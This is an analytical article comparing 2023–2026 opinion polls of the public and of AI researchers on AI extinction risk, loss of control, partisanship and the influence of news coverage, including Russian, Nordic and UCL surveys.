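| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Yahoo News and YouGov, in SmarterArticles, October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Is there a high risk of human extinction? | ABC News, October 2026 | 33% yes |
| Which three events are most likely to cause extinction? | Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026 | 34% name AI |
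| Which one cause is most likely? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% choose AI |

The way a question describes AI can also affect the answers. Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent expected more good than harm from AI, compared with only 9 per cent in a Monmouth University poll two months earlier. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might make people imagine something hostile. Differences in the answer options probably contributed too, since 46 per cent of Monmouth's respondents chose equal good and harm.

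### Fear without priority

People who think AI could end humanity do not necessarily treat it as an urgent political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters placed AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to worried voters who left AI off that list, because a voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first, especially if no candidate offers a plan to prevent extinction.

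In a March poll of 1,001 voters (Fox News, 2026), 66 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. More were that concerned about inflation (86 per cent) and attacks by Islamic terrorists (73 per cent).

When asked open-ended questions, people mostly mention everyday worries. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI in March and April. The most common worries were weak regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control of it.

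### Did the news change people's minds?

The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress, media attention and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" raised awareness in 2026. That is plausible, and its figures rose at about the right time. But its last two surveys were eight months apart, and people may have changed their minds for other reasons.

Other polls suggest that dramatic news coverage does not fully explain public worry about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53 per cent, so most of the increase came before the most dramatic coverage. People may still have become more worried about extinction, since this question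 asked only about daily life.

Politico conducted its poll within a week of Coxon's posts and in the three days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Landymore presented the results alongside both events but cited no earlier Politico result, so we can't tell whether respondents were reacting to the news or already held these opinions. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

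A fear can seem new because a survey has only just started asking about it. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek article, reports that AI has entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time, but it also explains that this was the first edition to ask specifically about fears of AI. The two AI fears in the top ten of the April 2026 survey were harm to politics and harm to the economy. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, a radio presenter summed up those results as "AI destroying the world", perhaps as a joke.

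#### Party

Partisanship has become a stronger rival explanation. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 people in October 2025, found that AI was not then a polarised issue. In June 2026 *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, still found negligible differences between the parties on safeguards. By the autumn the gaps on some questions were wide. An Associated Press-NORC poll from 24–28 September found a 22-point gap, as Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows how the gap in worry about extinction has opened since 2023.

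| Opinion | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Pointer) | 76% | 54% |
| High risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% | 60% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |

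Liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents, so the incidents alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned. Donald Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and many liberals distrust technology executives who have worked with him. Either could have produced the gap. Among conservatives, alarming news may have raised concern while the president's dismissal of it lowered concern, leaving their average unchanged. Some people may also have changed how they describe their politics, which would change the averages even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

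The divide between Harris and Trump voters is smaller for the most pessimistic answer. According to Landymore, the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

#### Personal experience

People's views of AI also come from using it and from worrying that it will replace them. The share of workers concerned that AI could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent in a year, according to TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses*. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults' views had changed most. Someone who thinks they lost a job to AI may be more inclined to believe worse things about it.

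In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly feared it would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already afraid may avoid it.

In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society, which suggests that opinions about AI's wider effects come from something other than personal experience. The news is one likely source of the gloomier view. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that Americans' main sources of information about AI include social media, traditional news and science communicators.

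#### Incidents, and the data that would help

Real events are the hardest cause to separate from news coverage, because almost everyone who knows about the Hugging Face attack learned of it from the news. But most participants in Engagious's focus groups in July and August had never heard of the attack, so it is doubtful that the attack alone moved the Observatory's result by ten points.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good starting point for a better test. The University of Pennsylvania centre put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It also recorded how much they had heard about AI, how often they used it and which party they supported. The second round ended just as the Hugging Face story broke, so it can serve as a baseline for the months that followed.

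A later round should ask what people had heard as well as how much. If coverage of the resignation raised concern, the rise should be largest among people who saw it, even when they are compared with members of the same party who use AI equally often. If party loyalty was responsible, opinions should have moved after politicians spoke, even among people who missed the original story. Changes in opinion that come from experience should appear among people whose work has changed, whatever they read. Ideally, each round would interview the same people, since those who follow AI news closely may already be more worried than others.

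Comparing countries could help separate the effect of an incident from the effect of its coverage, because newspapers in different countries reported the same attack differently. To learn whether the news changes which danger people fear, pollsters would have to ask Quinnipiac's question, which has people choose between humans and AI agents, both before and after a major story. They should also ask separately about extinction, because "harm to humanity" can mean many things.

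### A Russian poll

The research company Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science polled 1,800 adults in Russia online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, 18 per cent called the fears definitely justified, 41 per cent mostly justified, and 31 per cent exaggerated. The newspaper gave the combined share who called them justified as "more than 60 per cent", although the two figures add up to 59.

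Older Russians were the most worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 thinking the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. The pattern seems to be the reverse in the United States, where 70 per cent of people under 30 told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. The questions differ, so the countries may be less far apart than these figures suggest. The Russian question was only about losing control, so it cannot show whether Russians fear misusers more than machines.

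### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK, autumn 2025). Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 per cent, misinformation with 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs with 7.1 per cent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

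Specialists, like the public, mention harm by people more often than harm by machines. The gap depends partly on the categories, because Karanam's team counted worries about alignment and control (4 per cent) separately from worries about superintelligent or sentient AI (2 per cent). "Misuse" in their list means incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate, although the example they print is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Karanam notes that few of the researchers who mentioned misuse explained who would do it or how. One who did said they were worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", not about a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

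Karanam answers her question in the subtitle with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. A researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone might still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is happening now. Respondents also answered before the incidents of 2026.

In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, states that most of them saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. But 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought this somewhat plausible. Playtech led with the finding that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced AI. Sandle's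 Digital Journal article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both figures can be true, because the second includes researchers who wanted to stop it.

In November the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause "mänsklighetens undergång", roughly the downfall of humanity, which it defined as extinction before 2050 or a comparable, permanent loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at between 60 and 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and some declined to guess because too little is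 known. Omni's headline called the outcome a "catastrophe", which readers could easily take to mean something most people would survive.

In November, the American public affairs channel TVW also reported a survey figure in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance that AI "kills us all", if people keep building it, at about 10 per cent. But AI Impacts had asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and people might survive the latter. In its 2023 survey, the median was 5 per cent when the question was about advances in AI generally, and 10 per cent when it was about people failing to control AI. Loss of control is only one way advances in AI could lead to disaster, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet even specialists gave it the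 higher number.
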